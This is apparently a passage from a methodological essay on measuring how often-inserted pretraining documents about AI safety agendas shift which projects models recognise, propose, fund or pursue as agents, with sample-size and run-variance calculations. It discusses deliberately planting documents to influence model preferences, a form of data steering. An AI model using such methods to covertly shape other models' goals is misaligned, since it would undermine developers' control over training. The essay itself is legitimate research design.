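*a* = (*L* in the first model − *L* in the swapped model) / (2 × log of the frequency ratio)

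This gives (log 3 − log ½) / (2 × log 10), or about 0.39. Averaging the two log odds instead gives the preference that doesn't depend on frequency, which here favours baton testing by about 1.2 to 1. The formula doesn't work when one agenda has no documents, because the ratio is infinite. Models trained without documents on one agenda can be used to test whether an agenda needs to be in the corpus at all.

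The researchers would measure four outcomes in every model.

| Outcome | Test | Ability it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Ask what baton testing is, among questions about names that appear nowhere in the corpus | Recall |
| Unprompted naming | Ask for one project that would make AI safer | Salience |
| Choice under a budget | Describe both agendas and four others in the same tone and in varying order, then ask the model to fund one | Preference |
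| Agent work | Give an agent computing time and a free choice of safety project, then measure how it spends the time | Action |

The made-up names in the recognition test would show which models invent a plausible answer for any name. The budget test should run once with the agendas' names and once with only their descriptions. If frequency affected the model's choices only when the names were present, the model would be responding to a familiar label rather than to the idea.

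Agent work is the hardest outcome to measure. Both methods would have to succeed about equally often in the agents' test environment, or early results could override the initial choice. The researchers should record each agent's first project separately from the total time it spends on each project. Giving some agents a list that includes both agendas would show whether an agent that never thinks of baton testing on its own is willing to work on it.

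A model small enough to train 12 times might manage the first three tests but be unable to do research. A laboratory could instead insert the documents during the midtraining of a larger model, but Tice and colleagues found that documents added late in training affect a model differently from documents spread throughout it. Running both experiments would be informative if they gave similar results for naming and choice.

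The effect of a given number of documents also depends on the size of the corpus. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear between zero and 256 times in training, and found that models memorised a text better from the same number of copies when the corpus was smaller. If an agenda's share of the corpus is what counts, 100 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens would correspond to about 5,900 in Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens. For an author who publishes three essays, a null result at 100 documents would then suggest only that the essays are unlikely to matter.

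### How many proposals are enough?

Suppose baton testing makes up 2% of proposals at one frequency and 4% at another. The standard formula for the number of independent proposals needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Before rounding, the first term comes to 7.85:

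*n* = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

The number depends heavily on the elasticity. The table starts from 2% of proposals and shows what a tenfold increase in documents would do.

| Elasticity | Share after a tenfold increase | Proposals needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | about 13,600 |
| 0.31 | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 6% | about 360 |
| 1 | 17% | about 56 |

A study with a few hundred proposals could therefore miss a modest effect. Each proposal should come from a separate conversation, because the items in one list depend on one another. The researchers should also vary the wording of the request, since one phrasing might favor baton testing.

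Text proposals take little compute to generate, but 1,140 day-long agent sessions per group would take a lot. If agents had to choose between the two agendas, they would start out choosing each about 50% of the time, and detecting a rise to 60% would take about 385 sessions per group. This smaller test would measure which agenda agents prefer, but not whether they would think of the agenda themselves.

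### Why training runs limit the certainty

Collecting 1,140 proposals from each of two models can show that the models differ, but not that frequency caused the difference. Two models trained on exactly the same documents might also propose baton testing at different rates, because training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles the documents, and either could change how often a model proposes an idea.

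Repeating the same training doesn't always give the same model. *Rewriting History* retrained a 7-billion-parameter model from the same starting point on the same documents in the same order, and accuracy on one set of science questions still had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across three runs. The researchers attribute the variation to small differences in how the processors share the work.

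Scores also vary within a single training run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that differences of a few points on a grammar test were smaller than the variation between successive versions of the same model. It therefore averages scores over many versions, which would also be sensible when testing proposals, although this can't remove differences between runs.

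The variance of the measured difference has one part from each source:

variance = {2*s*² + [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *m*} / *k*

In this formula, *s* is the standard deviation between training runs, *m* is the number of proposals from each model, and *k* is the number of runs at each frequency. Adding runs shrinks both terms inside the braces, but adding proposals shrinks only the second.

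Suppose the share of proposals about baton testing varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With one run at each frequency, the difference between two frequencies would have a standard error of 1.4 points even with unlimited proposals, which is too large to distinguish a two-point effect from chance. With 1,140 proposals per model, researchers would need about six runs at each frequency to detect that effect, and ten times as many proposals would reduce the number of runs only to about five. The 12-model design provides six runs at each frequency, because each of the four amounts of text appears in six models.

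The one-point figure is a guess, since none of these experiments measured how much research proposals vary between training runs. Banaei and colleagues' results give some reason to expect less variation. Two official OLMo 2 runs, trained on the same midtraining data in different orders, assigned very similar probabilities to documents neither was trained on, typically differing by about a third of the effect of training on a document once. But post-training can make a slightly more probable idea appear in a large majority of answers, so proposals could vary more than probabilities do. Researchers should start by training several models on identical data and measuring how much their proposals differ.

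Giving every model the same post-training reduces the noise between them, but it tests only one recipe. If that recipe rewards practical-sounding proposals, it might hide an effect that another developer's recipe would preserve. Repeating post-training with a second recipe would help check for this, and it takes much less compute than repeating pretraining.

Testing many agendas in each training run would take less compute per agenda. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run by changing 1.8% of the data, and they reproduced the main results of five earlier studies. They tested for interactions between the experiments and found them negligible. Researchers could similarly insert 20 pairs of agendas into each model and assign the frequencies at random within each pair. The estimate would then depend less on the peculiarities of baton testing and ledger testing.

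Safety agendas are more likely to interfere with one another than Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments were, since those covered subjects as different as arithmetic and privacy. When a model is asked for only one project, a rise in the share of proposals about baton testing lowers the share for everything else. Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training some models with only part of their inserted text. Training a few models with just one pair of agendas would check for it here.
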